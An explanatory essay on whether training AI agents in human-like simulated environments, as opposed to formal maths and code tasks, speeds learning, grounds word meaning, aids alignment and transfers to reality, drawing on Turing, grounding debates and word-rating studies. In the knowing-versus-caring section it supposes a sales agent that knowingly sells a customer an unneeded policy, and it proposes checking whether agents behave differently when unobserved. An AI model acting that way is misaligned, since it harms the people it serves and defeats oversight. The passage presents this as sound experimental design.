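# Training AI in human-like environments: what it teaches about human concerns, and what carries over to the real world

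## The two kinds of training and the four claims at issue

An AI system can learn by acting in a setting that resembles human life, such as a simulated house, a society of simulated people or an imitation office. It can also learn by solving formal problems, chiefly in mathematics, logic and computer code, where a program can check the answers. Researchers disagree about whether practice in human-like settings makes learning faster, gives words firmer meaning or brings a system closer to human values. They also disagree about how much of what the system learns carries over to the real world.

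The choice between the two kinds of training is older than the phrase "artificial intelligence". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing estimated that sixty people would need about fifty years to write out an adult mind as a program. He wanted a quicker way, so he suggested writing a simpler program, resembling a child's mind, and educating it. Its teachers could start with "a very abstract activity, like the playing of chess", or they could give the machine the best sense organs that money could buy and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. Turing did not know which was right and thought that "both approaches should be tried".

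Turing considered building a machine with a body in 1948. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, he thought this was probably the "sure" way to a thinking machine, but too slow and impractical. He chose instead to pursue a brain more or less without a body, which could start on games and languages. He also noted that even a robot would have no contact with food, sex or sport. The same objection applies to simulated bodies today, because a system can have simulated hands and a kitchen without ever being hungry.

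### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent is a system that takes in information and chooses actions. In training, it acts on an environment, which returns observations and rewards. A reward is a number that scores how well things are going. Suppose the task is to wash a cup in a simulated kitchen. The simulator sends the agent an observation of a cup on the table, a sink and a closed cupboard. When the agent picks up the cup, the simulator updates the kitchen and returns a new observation with a reward of 0. The agent also gets 0 for walking to the sink and for putting the cup under the tap. When it turns the water on, it gets a reward of 1.

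Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, give the standard mathematical version of this loop. The state of the kitchen includes what is in the cupboard. The observation does not, so the agent has to choose on the basis of its history, meaning everything it has observed, done and earned so far. The rule that turns a history into probabilities for each possible action is the agent's policy. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

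$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

where $r_0, r_1, \dots$ are the successive rewards and $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a cup washed on the fourth action is worth $0.9^3$, or about 0.73. An agent that dithers until the tenth action gets $0.9^9$, about 0.39.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error in such a loop: actions that earn reward become more likely. Turing described the same principle for his child machine, and remarked that his definitions of reward and punishment presupposed no feelings on the machine's part. One method now in wide use, group relative policy optimization, has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with each other. Each attempt gets a score

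$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\mu$ the group's average and $\sigma$ the group's standard deviation. If two attempts out of four succeed, with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The successes score +1 and the failures −1, and the update makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. If all four succeed, or all four fail, every score is zero and the agent learns nothing from the rewards. An environment therefore has to keep offering tasks that the agent can sometimes do.

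Most of the agents in current research are large language models, neural networks that produce text. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Developers then train the model further. In fine-tuning, it learns to imitate a smaller set of examples, often successful attempts by a stronger model. In RL, it makes its own attempts and the environment scores them.

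The same machinery works for formal training. The observation is an algebra problem, the action is an answer, and a checking program returns 1 or 0. The learning algorithm can be identical in both kinds of training, so the dispute is about what the environment contains. But the two kinds often differ in format as well as content. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) separates training on single responses, where the model sees everything relevant, from training over many steps with only partial observations. Formal problems often take the single-response form and human-like tasks the many-step form, although a long programming job has many steps and a single reply to a grieving friend has one. An experiment that compares single-response algebra with many steps of simulated housework therefore changes both content and format.

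### Three kinds of human-like environment

A human-like environment contains things people deal with, and the experiments use three quite different sorts.

Physical simulators model rooms, objects and some physics. An agent in one learns that cups fall and that doors have to be opened. Developers use these simulators because practice in the real world is expensive and dangerous, and because nobody can rerun a real event exactly. Li and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which would learn slowly and at great risk if it had to make its mistakes on public roads.

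Simulated people and societies give an agent something a physics engine doesn't, which is contact with others who want things, take offence, bargain or keep promises. Developers now commonly have another language model play these parts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a language model can serve as the agent, the environment or both, and that as the environment it can determine what happens next and what reward the agent gets. One worry is that a simulated customer's anger is a model's guess at anger, drawn from text. This kind of environment is the least developed of the three. Li and colleagues sort existing environments into eight domains, which include graphical interfaces, games, tools, code and embodied tasks, but not simulated society. They also find existing environments poorly suited to settings with several agents.

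Software workplaces reproduce the screens and tools of office work, such as a browser, a mailbox, a customer database, and a code repository. They fall between the two kinds of training because their tasks involve human concerns, such as somebody's refund or calendar, but a program can often check the outcome automatically. An agent can get full marks for issuing the right refund even if its training never addressed why the customer was upset.

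### What counts as a body

Much of the case for human-like training is made in terms of embodiment, the idea that intelligence depends on having a body that senses and acts. Most definitions accept a simulated body. *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (Tan and Jaiswal, 2023) defines embodiment as engagement with a "physical or virtual environment" through sensing and movement, and *Exploring Embodied Multimodal Large Models* (2025) also allows a physical or virtual body. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025) includes on-screen avatars and smart glasses, where the wearer's body serves as the agent's, but excludes agents that exist only on the web without a visual form. Some engineering work still uses the term more strictly. *6G Communication Networks Enabling Embodied Agents* (2026) reserves it for real machines such as robotic arms and unmanned vehicles.

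Under the definition Fung and colleagues use, an agent in a software workplace has a human-like environment but no body, so evidence about bodies does not automatically apply to it.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) treats embodiment as a matter of degree, set by how far the environment can change the agent's own senses, policy and means of action. An ordinary simulated agent formally qualifies because rewards from the environment change its policy, but the simulated world usually can't change its senses or its repertoire of movements. An agent that had to find some resource to keep its eyesight sharp would be more embodied, and living organisms are the most embodied. A model practising algebra also seems to meet the minimum standard, since reward changes its policy too. The interesting differences must therefore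 lie at higher degrees of embodiment, where the environment can damage the agent.

### The text that comes before either kind of training

Turing's child machine was to start out like a notebook of mostly blank sheets. Today's language models, by contrast, are pre-trained on a vast record of human life, including novels, quarrels, recipes, court judgments and advice columns, before they practice algebra or act in a simulated kitchen. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) describes RL on such a model as refining a policy that already has broad knowledge of the world, whereas an agent without that knowledge has to go through many useless situations before it finds anything worth repeating.

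Turing recognized that teaching by reward and punishment alone would be slow, because the pupil receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. He gave the example of a child who has to discover a poem by guessing, is hit for every wrong guess, and ends up very sore. He wanted most of the teaching to go through a separate "unemotional" channel that used some language. He didn't think it mattered much that the machine lacked legs or eyes, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. Pre-training on text is roughly this kind of channel, but it runs in only one direction.

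Most experiments therefore measure what some human-like or formal practice adds to a pre-trained model, by comparing scores. If practice in a simulated kitchen produces a small gain, the practice may teach little, or the model may have already learned most of it from text. A large gain may mean that the model learned something new, or that practice drew out what it had already learned. Even a model that trains only on mathematics after pre-training has already learned about other subjects from text.

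*EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) provides a rare clean test. Its challenge allows models to train only on 863 hours of video recorded from young children's point of view, with the accompanying speech. The paper's baseline models scored near chance on tests of matching words and sentences to pictures. Models of the same two designs, trained on a comparable quantity of captioned pictures, approached the level of CLIP, a well-known model trained on pictures and text from across the web. The researchers attribute the difference to how well the words fit the pictures. People around a toddler mostly do not describe what the toddler is looking at, so the match between words and images in the children's video was only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.916 for the captions.

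This result counts against the idea that a child's-eye view is enough by itself, at least for the two designs tested. It is much weaker evidence about learning by acting, because the models only watched recordings. They could not reach for a cup, look where someone was pointing or ask to hear a word again, as real children do.

### Four separate claims

Arguments for human-like training tend to run four claims together, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

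The claim about speed is that a system practising in a human-like environment needs less data or practice to reach a given level of skill than one practising on formal problems. This is usually called sample efficiency. Fung and colleagues list more human-like learning, from rich sensory experience, among the possible benefits of embodiment, though they call it an area of growing exploration and treat it as secondary to more practical purposes. A fair test gives both systems the same amount of practice and then sets tasks that neither has met. Testers also have to define "the same amount", because a system trained in a physical simulator might do better than the other if practice is measured in attempts, but much worse if it is measured in computing time.

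Grounding is the link between a word and the thing or experience it stands for. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols could acquire that link. The claim is that acting in a world can supply it and text cannot. Tan and Jaiswal argue that every explanation of how anyone knows a banana is ripe enough to eat ends with somebody who ate a banana of about that shade and came to no harm. A sceptic can answer that people write such things down, and that most of what anyone knows about poisonous mushrooms is second-hand too. The crux is whether a learner can have grounding if all of its experience is second-hand.

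The alignment claim is that human-like training brings a system closer to human values. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue for an ambitious version. They reason that an agent that can suffer damage and die must keep its future options open. Over a long enough time, those options depend on other agents, so it needs accurate models of those agents and gains a reason to protect them. They offer this as an argument and outline how it might be studied in RL. Some safety researchers reach nearly the opposite conclusion and would keep people out of the training altogether, a proposal called STEM AI.

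Transfer is the claim that what a system learns in simulation still works in practice. The sim-to-real gap is the loss in performance or conduct when the system moves from simulation to the real world. Tan and Jaiswal accept virtual bodies in their definition, but they doubt that success in a simulation would convince anyone of general intelligence, because the real world is uncontrolled and never repeats itself. Li and colleagues report that researchers have good methods for checking whether an environment works correctly but have done much less on measuring its fidelity, or how closely it matches the real thing. Critics of formal training rarely acknowledge its advantage here, which is that a proof that is valid in training is valid anywhere. Formal training still has a transfer problem, because skill at proofs may not help with anything else.

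### Knowing and caring

The alignment claim involves a further distinction, between understanding people's concerns and being moved by them. Consider a swindler who telephones a widow and poses as her bank. He knows that she is lonely, that she fears becoming a burden to her children and that she trusts a patient voice. He could predict what would distress her better than most of her friends could, and he uses this knowledge to take her savings. His human model, meaning his internal account of how people think, what they want and how they react, is excellent, but it doesn't motivate him to leave her alone.

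Knowing here means being able to predict what people value, and caring means being moved to act by it, with or without feeling. In the agent's loop, an accurate prediction that an action will hurt someone is one more piece of information, and the policy may avoid the harm, ignore it or make use of it. Turing's design already separated knowing from acting. His machine would store propositions, including orders, and he specified that it "should be so constructed" that it would automatically carry out an order it had accepted as well established. The builder had to supply the step from accepting "do your homework now" to starting the homework.

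Pre-training probably supplies much of a model's knowledge of human concerns. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that current systems must grasp concepts such as helpfulness and honesty very early, because their initial training consists of human writing. It also grants that a system can understand these concepts without being motivated by them. So when a model answers questions about norms better after training in a simulated society, the result counts as evidence of knowledge, not motivation, until someone has examined how the model behaves.

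Research on psychopathy offers an imperfect human parallel. Its findings are mixed, and *Rational, emotional, or both?* suggests as one possible explanation that psychopathic people can tell right from wrong but lack sufficient motivation to act on it. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that asked American online workers either whether they found an action acceptable or whether society would. Its results suggest that people with different levels of psychopathy differ both in their grasp of what society thinks and in their own standards. In people, the two seem to be only partly separable. An article from USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, calls AI agents sociopathic by nature, on the grounds that they predict and perform emotion but feel none. That conclusion is too quick, because even if AI agents feel nothing, that does not settle what their training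 has disposed them to do.

To test whether an agent cares about a person's needs or only knows about them, an experimenter needs a situation where the agent is rewarded for acting against those needs. For example, an agent in a simulated sales office might be rewarded for every policy it sells, then meet a customer who plainly does not need insurance. If the agent can say that the customer does not need the policy and sells it anyway, it knows and does not care. If it declines the sale, the result is still ambiguous because the agent may expect a penalty for bad sales, so the experimenter has to run the case again with no penalty and no sign that anyone is checking.

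## How contact with a world may give words their meaning

The claim that words need contact with a world to have meaning rests largely on two thought experiments. In one, somebody tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary, and in the other, an octopus taps into a telegraph cable. Both are meant to show that a learner who has only words can't work out what things they stand for.

### The dictionary and the octopus

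When the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out the symbol grounding problem in 1990, he had in mind the AI programs of the time, which stored knowledge as symbols and handled them by explicit rules. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives the example of SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968. A user could type "Pick up a big red block" and SHRDLU would move a block in a small simulated world. SHRDLU could do this because Winograd had specified by hand which property of the simulated blocks corresponded to the word "red".

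In Harnad's thought experiment, a learner who knows no language gets a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese, with no programmer to help. Every word it looks up is defined only by more Chinese characters. It might become very good at predicting which characters follow which without ever discovering that one of them stands for horses. The symbols have meaning only for people who already read Chinese. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) describes such meaning as "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", like the meaning of the words in a book, which exists only for its readers.

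Harnad thought the senses could solve the problem. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), he proposed that a basic set of symbols should rest on two kinds of sensory record. One preserves the pattern an object makes on the sense organs, and the other keeps only the features that distinguish one kind of object from another. The learner can then define the remaining words using the basic ones. In Harnad's example, someone who can recognize horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a description. So even on his view, a learner might need only a modest amount of direct experience, because most words could be learned from other words.

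Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English-speaking castaways live on neighbouring islands and telegraph each other through a cable. An extremely clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering both castaways. Its replies are convincing at first. But when one castaway asks how to build a coconut catapult, Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail, because it has never come across a coconut.

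They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate. Since text contains only the expressions, they argue, a learner with nothing but text cannot form and test guesses about what people meant, and its use of language will eventually differ from how people use it.

That prediction has held up poorly. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. In their version of the story, the castaways may never notice the substitution. The octopus still seems to mean nothing by "coconut", but the argument no longer predicts any mistake that an examiner could catch. Experiments can now test how much a learner can work out about coconuts from text, but whether its word "coconut" refers to coconuts is mostly a philosophical question.

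### What text carries

People write that coconuts fall, float and crack open on rocks because coconuts do those things, so patterns among words preserve some of the patterns among things. A language model uses these patterns by representing each word as a vector, a long list of numbers. Training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. Linguists proposed long ago that one can infer a word's meaning from its contexts, an idea known as the distributional hypothesis.

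The vectors contain some information about the senses. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) cites several studies that found correlations between word vectors and human perceptual and bodily experience. People can also learn through language about senses they lack. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people born with limited vision represented colour concepts much as sighted people do. The comparison with word vectors is imperfect, because a blind person has other senses and a lifetime of conversation with people who can see.

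Structure may still not be enough for reference. For example, a stranger with an accurate but unlabelled street plan could work out the shortest route between two squares without knowing which city the plan showed.

### Whether a model's words can refer

Coelho Mollo and Millière call the modern version of Harnad's puzzle the vector grounding problem, because language models compute with vectors rather than symbols. They find that researchers use "grounding" in at least five senses. Referential grounding connects a word to something in the world, sensorimotor grounding connects it to a system's records of sights, sounds and movements, and relational grounding connects it to other words, as "bachelor" connects to "unmarried". In communicative grounding, two speakers work out a shared understanding in conversation, and in epistemic grounding, a system connects a word to a store of facts. They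 argue that only referential grounding solves the problem.

This counts against Harnad's own solution. A machine that links "horse" to a stored image of a horse has linked one internal item to another, which still leaves unexplained what makes the image an image of horses. Adding a camera to a language model doesn't explain this by itself.

On their account, an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection has given it the function of doing so. A car's fuel gauge meets both conditions, because its needle carries information about how much fuel is in the tank and people put it in the car for that reason. Tree rings meet only the first, because they carry information about the tree's age but nothing selected them for doing so.

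A language model's states can carry information about the world because the world affects what people write, and the model is trained on their text. To explain how training selects states for carrying this information, Coelho Mollo and Millière point especially to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Suppose the judges give low ratings to answers that say Paris is in Germany. Training then favours internal states that track where Paris is, because they track it. If this is right, a system's words can refer without the system having senses or a body, and having them doesn't guarantee that its words refer. The claim is only about reference, and they do not argue that the models understand anything.

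In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved. One difficulty is that human judges reward what they believe or like. Training may then select a state because it tracks the judges' opinions about Paris, which differ from the facts whenever the judges are wrong.

The selection account also implies that an agent that learned "cup" only in a simulated kitchen would have a word for simulated cups, which are entries in a computer's memory, much as SHRDLU had a word for its blocks. This is because training would have rewarded the agent for keeping track of those entries. A pre-trained model is better placed because it already has the word's ordinary use. Formal training also does fairly well on this account. When a checking program runs code that a model has written, training favours states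 that track what the code does, and the code doesn't stand in for anything else.

### Comparing people's ratings with models'

An experiment can measure how closely a model's associations with a word resemble a person's, though it can't settle what the word refers to. Xu and colleagues made this comparison for 4,442 words on 18 dimensions. Seven dimensions covered qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as whether a word names something good or bad, how exciting it is and how easy it is to picture. Six covered how much people experience the thing through touch, hearing, smell, sight, taste and sensations inside the body. The other five covered actions with the foot or leg, the hand or arm, the mouth or throat, the torso and the rest of the head. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants.

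The researchers gave four models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI and PaLM and Gemini from Google, nearly the same instructions as the human raters. They turned pictures and tables into text and adjusted the wording to get answers in a usable format. When they asked how far the model experienced a word through the senses or movement, they kept getting the reply that it had no body, so they had to ask how far human beings did instead.

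They checked whether each model's ratings matched one person's ratings less closely than another person's did. The table gives the number of dimensions on which they found no good evidence that the model did worse.

| Kind of dimension | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No particular sense or movement (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sensory (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Motor (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

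*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports the size of the gap for the two OpenAI models as correlations. A correlation of 1 means that a model ranks the words exactly as people do, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. On the seven dimensions not tied to a particular sense or movement, the median was 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4, compared with 0.35 and 0.57 on the sensory and motor dimensions. Both models exceeded 0.90 on whether a word names something good or bad, but they reached only 0.38 and 0.58 on actions with the foot or leg.

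GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, and the 2025 paper links their better scores to the images. The more closely a dimension was related to vision in the human ratings, the more GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5. Closeness to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement between dimensions, but only about 26% when Gemini was compared with PaLM. Ratings for touch improved too, perhaps because a learner can infer something about how an object feels from seeing it.

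But OpenAI and Google changed much else between these models, and two other results suggest that pictures were not essential. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested two sizes of Llama 3.1, which also handles only text. The smaller model's sensory ratings had a correlation of −0.16 with people's, and the larger model's had a correlation of 0.73. A large enough model can evidently learn a good deal about the senses from text alone, although Xu and colleagues estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read the text used to train GPT-3.

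### Newer models and what they leave out

The Llama comparison comes from Chlapanis and colleagues, whose study is the closest thing to a replication on 2026 models. They tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 751 nouns and 14 dimensions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average correlation, at 0.76. The paper gives the human ceiling, which is the expected agreement between two panels of people, as 0.89 in one place and 0.78 in another, so the best model is either somewhat below human level or practically at it.

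The correlations behind these averages are uneven. Sensory ratings have largely caught up, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.89 for the leading Claude, GPT and Gemini models. On the one motor dimension, self-motion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.58 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 0.12, and larger models were not reliably better. Every model, large or small, scored between 0.58 and 0.84 on the social dimension and on the group covering emotion, morality and thought.

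Models did much worse on a different task. Chlapanis and colleagues gave them 293 abstract words and asked for four properties or situations associated with each. A person who hears "art" might mention a painting, a concert or a feeling of awe. The researchers sorted the answers into sensory and motor content, inner states and emotions, social content, and purely verbal associations, and compared how often models and people gave each kind for each word. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, while the estimated human ceiling was 0.97. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did. Larger models did no better, and the models resembled each other more than they resembled people.

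The comparison is a little harsh on the models, because the human ceiling measures agreement between two panels, and a single person's answers would also differ from a panel's average. On concrete words, the best model reached only 0.53 against a human figure of at least 0.92, although Chlapanis and colleagues describe the gap as specific to abstract words. Still, answers across the models mentioned too few feelings, and the models clearly encode more about feelings than those answers show. When the researchers amplified an internal feature linked to inner states in a small Gemma model, it produced more properties of that kind.

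Fine-tuning can also bring a model's ratings much closer to people's without giving it any senses. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on people's sensory and motor ratings of English words. The correlation between the model's arrangement of concepts by these features and the human one rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English correlation to 0.577. Training in a question-and-answer format helped much less, and on five of eleven dimensions the resulting ratings were no better than the original model's. So human-like ratings do not show that a system has had the experiences it is rating, and poor ratings do not show that only experience could improve them.

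### Pain, shame and fairness

The words that matter most for human concerns differ in what a learner would need to master them. "Pain" names a feeling, and having that feeling may well require a body. But much of what people know about pain concerns its causes and effects: what hurts, how long it lasts, why a child with earache can't sleep, what helps. People have written all of this down. When rating how much people experience things through sensations inside the body, GPT-4 agreed with a person about as closely as another person would, while GPT-3.5 did not. A physical simulator would add little here. It can lower an agent's health score when the agent touches a stove, but that doesn't mean the agent feels pain. Whether a system that felt needs would also care about others is a separate question.

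Fairness has no characteristic sensation, and nobody can point to it the way they can point to a horse. People settle what counts as fair by arguing about it. When two sisters divide a cake and the younger one objects, the older one learns something about the word "fair" that she couldn't have learned by looking at the cake. This is close to what Coelho Mollo and Millière call communicative grounding. A language model has read about far more of these arguments than any child has witnessed, but without taking part in them. Human feedback provides some correction, but it comes from a judge scoring an answer, not from someone who lost out in the dispute. Practice with simulated people could provide more. The worry about judges' opinions is also less serious for "fair" than it was for "Paris", since what people judge to be fair is at least part of what the word is about.

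Shame combines the two. It involves a hot face and a wish to disappear, and also a rule and the thought of other people knowing. A learner can pick up the rule and the role of the audience from text, along with the fact that both vary between communities, but it can't get the feeling of a hot face that way.

Different kinds of human-like training would help with different words. Physical practice would help with motor associations, where the measured gap in ratings is largest, but how strongly people associate a word with using their legs has little to do with what matters to them. The models rate words fairly well on social and moral associations when asked. Their more relevant weakness is that feelings come up too rarely in their output when nobody has mentioned them. An assistant with the same weakness might plan a round of redundancies without mentioning humiliation, although no one has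 shown that word lists predict such failures.

### An argument from animal brains

*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers have the order of learning backwards. An animal first acquires a world model, an internal account of its surroundings and of how its actions change them. Humans later attach language to theirs. A child, for example, has usually broken something before she learns the word "fragile". Developers of embodied AI often start with a language model and then add sight and movement. The paper ends by suggesting that AI trained through continuous interaction with humans and other agents could form representations closer to ours, including representations of values and norms.

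The early steps of the argument rest on measurements. In rats, "place cells" in a brain region called the hippocampus fire at particular locations, and "grid cells" in the nearby entorhinal cortex fire at points on a hexagonal lattice. Some grid-cell activity appears before the animal has any experience of navigating. The same system also responds to things that aren't places. When rats learned to release a lever at a certain pitch, cells in this system fired at particular pitches. In another study, people learned how competent and popular fictional characters were, then drew inferences about them in a brain scanner. Activity in the entorhinal cortex showed the sixfold pattern that a hexagonal grid would produce.

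These recordings show similar patterns of activity in different tasks. Pezzulo and colleagues say that evolution may have reused circuits for finding one's way to think about social standing, but this is an interpretation of the recordings. The brain regulates the inside of the body and anticipates needs such as food and warmth, and they suggest that joy or sadness may be the brain's estimate of the resulting bodily states. They also hold that people build shared models of norms through social practice. This is plausible, but none of the recordings they describe shows anyone learning a norm.

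Extending the argument from people to machines is conjecture. Pezzulo and colleagues say that the human case "raises the possibility", and they report no trained system that confirms it. They also raise the main objections, which are that nobody knows which features of animal brains are essential to intelligence and which are accidents of evolution, and that active and passive learners may arrive at similar representations of some subjects anyway. The word ratings give the second objection some support, since models that learned mostly from text already come fairly close to people on social and moral associations.

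A researcher could test the conjecture by training two copies of one pre-trained model for the same amount of computing time, one among simulated people and the other on mathematics, and then prompting both for associations with "shame". If the socially trained copy's answers moved towards the human pattern and the other's did not, Pezzulo and colleagues would have their first direct evidence, though only about the model's knowledge. The researcher would have to keep lists of human associations out of the training, because Wu and colleagues have shown how much such data can change a model's answers even without social training.

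## Whether a richer world makes learning faster

Sample efficiency is the amount of data or practice a learner needs to reach a fixed score. Suppose two learners practise on different material and then take the same test, following instructions in houses neither has seen. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Practice examples | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 40% |
| 2,000 | 70% | 55% |
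| 4,000 | 75% | 70% |
| 8,000 | 78% | 82% |

If the target is 70%, A needs 2,000 examples and B needs 4,000, so A is twice as efficient. If the target is 80%, B is more efficient, because A has not reached it even after 8,000 examples. A claim that one kind of training is faster therefore needs a target score as well as an agreed measure of practice. If each of A's examples takes five times as much computing as one of B's, A's 2,000 examples take as much computing as 10,000 of B's, and A is slower even at 70%.

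Most experiments on this question fix the amount of data and compare scores. A higher score on the same data suggests a more efficient learner, but doesn't show how much extra data the lower-scoring one would need to catch up.

### Why extra signals can help or hurt

A rich world can give a learner several signals for one fact. A child who knocks a glass off the table sees it fall, hears it smash and hears her father say "glass". A learner with only text has to work out what glasses are like from many separate sentences. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024), a report on a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of language, cites research linking sight to faster language learning. It also notes that children learn nouns more easily than verbs, arguably because nouns are easier to connect with something visible. But blind children learn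 language largely without difficulty, so sight can't be essential.

Extra signals can also mislead. The father may say "glass" while the child is looking at the dustpan, or a minute after the pieces have gone in the bin. The learner then has to use some of its data to learn which sights to ignore. If a model can answer most questions from the text alone, it may never learn to use the pictures. Rich experience is also harder to produce, because somebody has to film it or a computer has to simulate it.

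### Pictures for a learner with a child's share of words

Children hear fewer than 100 million words by age 13, according to the estimate in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023). Language models typically train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. The BabyLM challenge, first held in 2023, asks teams to train the best model they can on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in some tracks. If children need fewer words partly because of what they see and do, adding pictures to a small amount of text should help a model learn.

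The first contest had a track that let teams use unlimited material other than language, such as pictures, music or speech recordings. The winning team succeeded by changing the order of its training texts, and the organisers concluded that nobody had explored pictures thoroughly. So in 2024 they added a multimodal track, for models that learn from both text and images. They supplied 50 million words of ordinary text and another 50 million words of captions, with 2.9 million pictures. Teams could add as many pictures as they liked.

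Three teams entered eight models, and none beat the best of the standard models that the organisers set as baselines. That baseline averaged 65.2 on the language tests, while the top entries averaged 61.3. A text-only baseline with the same number of words averaged 64.8, so the pictures appear to have made almost no difference to language skills. The comparison is loose because the two baselines had different designs and half of the multimodal model's words came from captions, which are a poor sample of English. With only three teams, the results may also reflect how little effort went into the problem more than how hard it is.

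Citing earlier work, Hu and colleagues warn that even when pictures make a model more sample-efficient, the gain can disappear with longer training, as learner A's lead does in the table. They also found that entries that used more computing tended to score higher in every track. A team can therefore appear to have found a more efficient method when it has only trained its model for longer.

By 2026 the organisers had dropped the separate track. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), their call for papers, explains that no multimodal submission had outperformed the baselines. Teams may still use pictures, but those that do now compete with everyone else.

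### A child's view of the world

In 2024, Vong and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera worn by a single child, which is much messier data than captioned photographs. According to Lin and colleagues, the model learned to connect some words with the right objects, which had been an open question for such footage, though researchers still doubt how robust this learning is. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary family life contains information a model can learn from, but it doesn't establish that this information makes learning fast.

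Lin and colleagues blame the near-chance scores in EgoBabyVLM, their own challenge with 863 hours of such video, on the poor match between what people say around toddlers and what the toddlers are looking at. To measure this match, they used an existing model that turns both an utterance and a picture into vectors. Let $c_i$ be the vector for the $i$-th utterance and $v_i$ the vector for the picture that went with it. The cosine of the angle between them is high when the model finds that words and picture fit. Their alignment score is

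$$\mathcal{A} = \mathrm{JSD}(P \parallel Q)$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of $\cos(c_i, v_i)$ over the real pairs, and $Q$ is the distribution after the researchers randomly shuffle the utterances among the pictures. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different two distributions are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. A score near 0 therefore means that the words people actually said fit the scene hardly better than random words from the same recordings.

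The score depends on what the measuring model can recognize, because a real match it misses counts as no match. Lin and colleagues repeated the measurement with a stronger model, and the score for the infants' video rose only from 0.012 to 0.059. The next table shows the original alignment scores alongside test results for two designs, one that learns to match words with pictures and another that learns to write captions. The tests cover nouns, adjectives and simple grammar, and guessing would score 50%.

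| Training material | Alignment | Matching model | Captioning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants' head cameras | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' wearable cameras | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned pictures | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

These materials differ in other ways too. For example, an average utterance in the infants' video has five words, while an average caption has ten. So the researchers also deliberately mismatched some of the captioned pictures. The matching model's score fell from 66.5% to 65.9% with a quarter of the captions shuffled, to 64.6% with half, to 61.2% with three quarters, and to chance with all of them. This is convincing evidence that mismatch causes failure, but the matching model still kept about two thirds of its advantage over guessing when three captions in four were wrong. The captioning model had already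 dropped to chance by then.

The researchers also tested each model's text component on language alone, before and after training with the infants' video, which shows more directly whether seeing helps with language. The training made both models slightly worse. The matching model's score fell from 72.4% to 71.4%, and the captioning model's fell from 58.8% to 54.6%.

Children evidently use the same material in ways these models don't. Lin and colleagues suggest that a better learner would follow people's gaze and pointing, remember what was in view a moment ago, and connect words with actions and their effects. Children do all of these things, and it's plausible that they help, but the study tested none of them. If the suggestions are right, richer footage won't help much until models can do these things too.

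### Words that start from pictures

Bylinina (2026), in *Augustinian BabyLM*, avoided the noise by showing the model no images during training. A language model normally starts with a random vector for each word and improves it during training. Bylinina replaced some of these random vectors with visual ones. For a word such as "banana", she took every labelled region showing a banana in four picture collections, ran the regions through a vision model and used the average of the results as the word's starting vector. The language model then trained only on text, making ten passes over about 9.9 million words as it learned to fill in hidden words.

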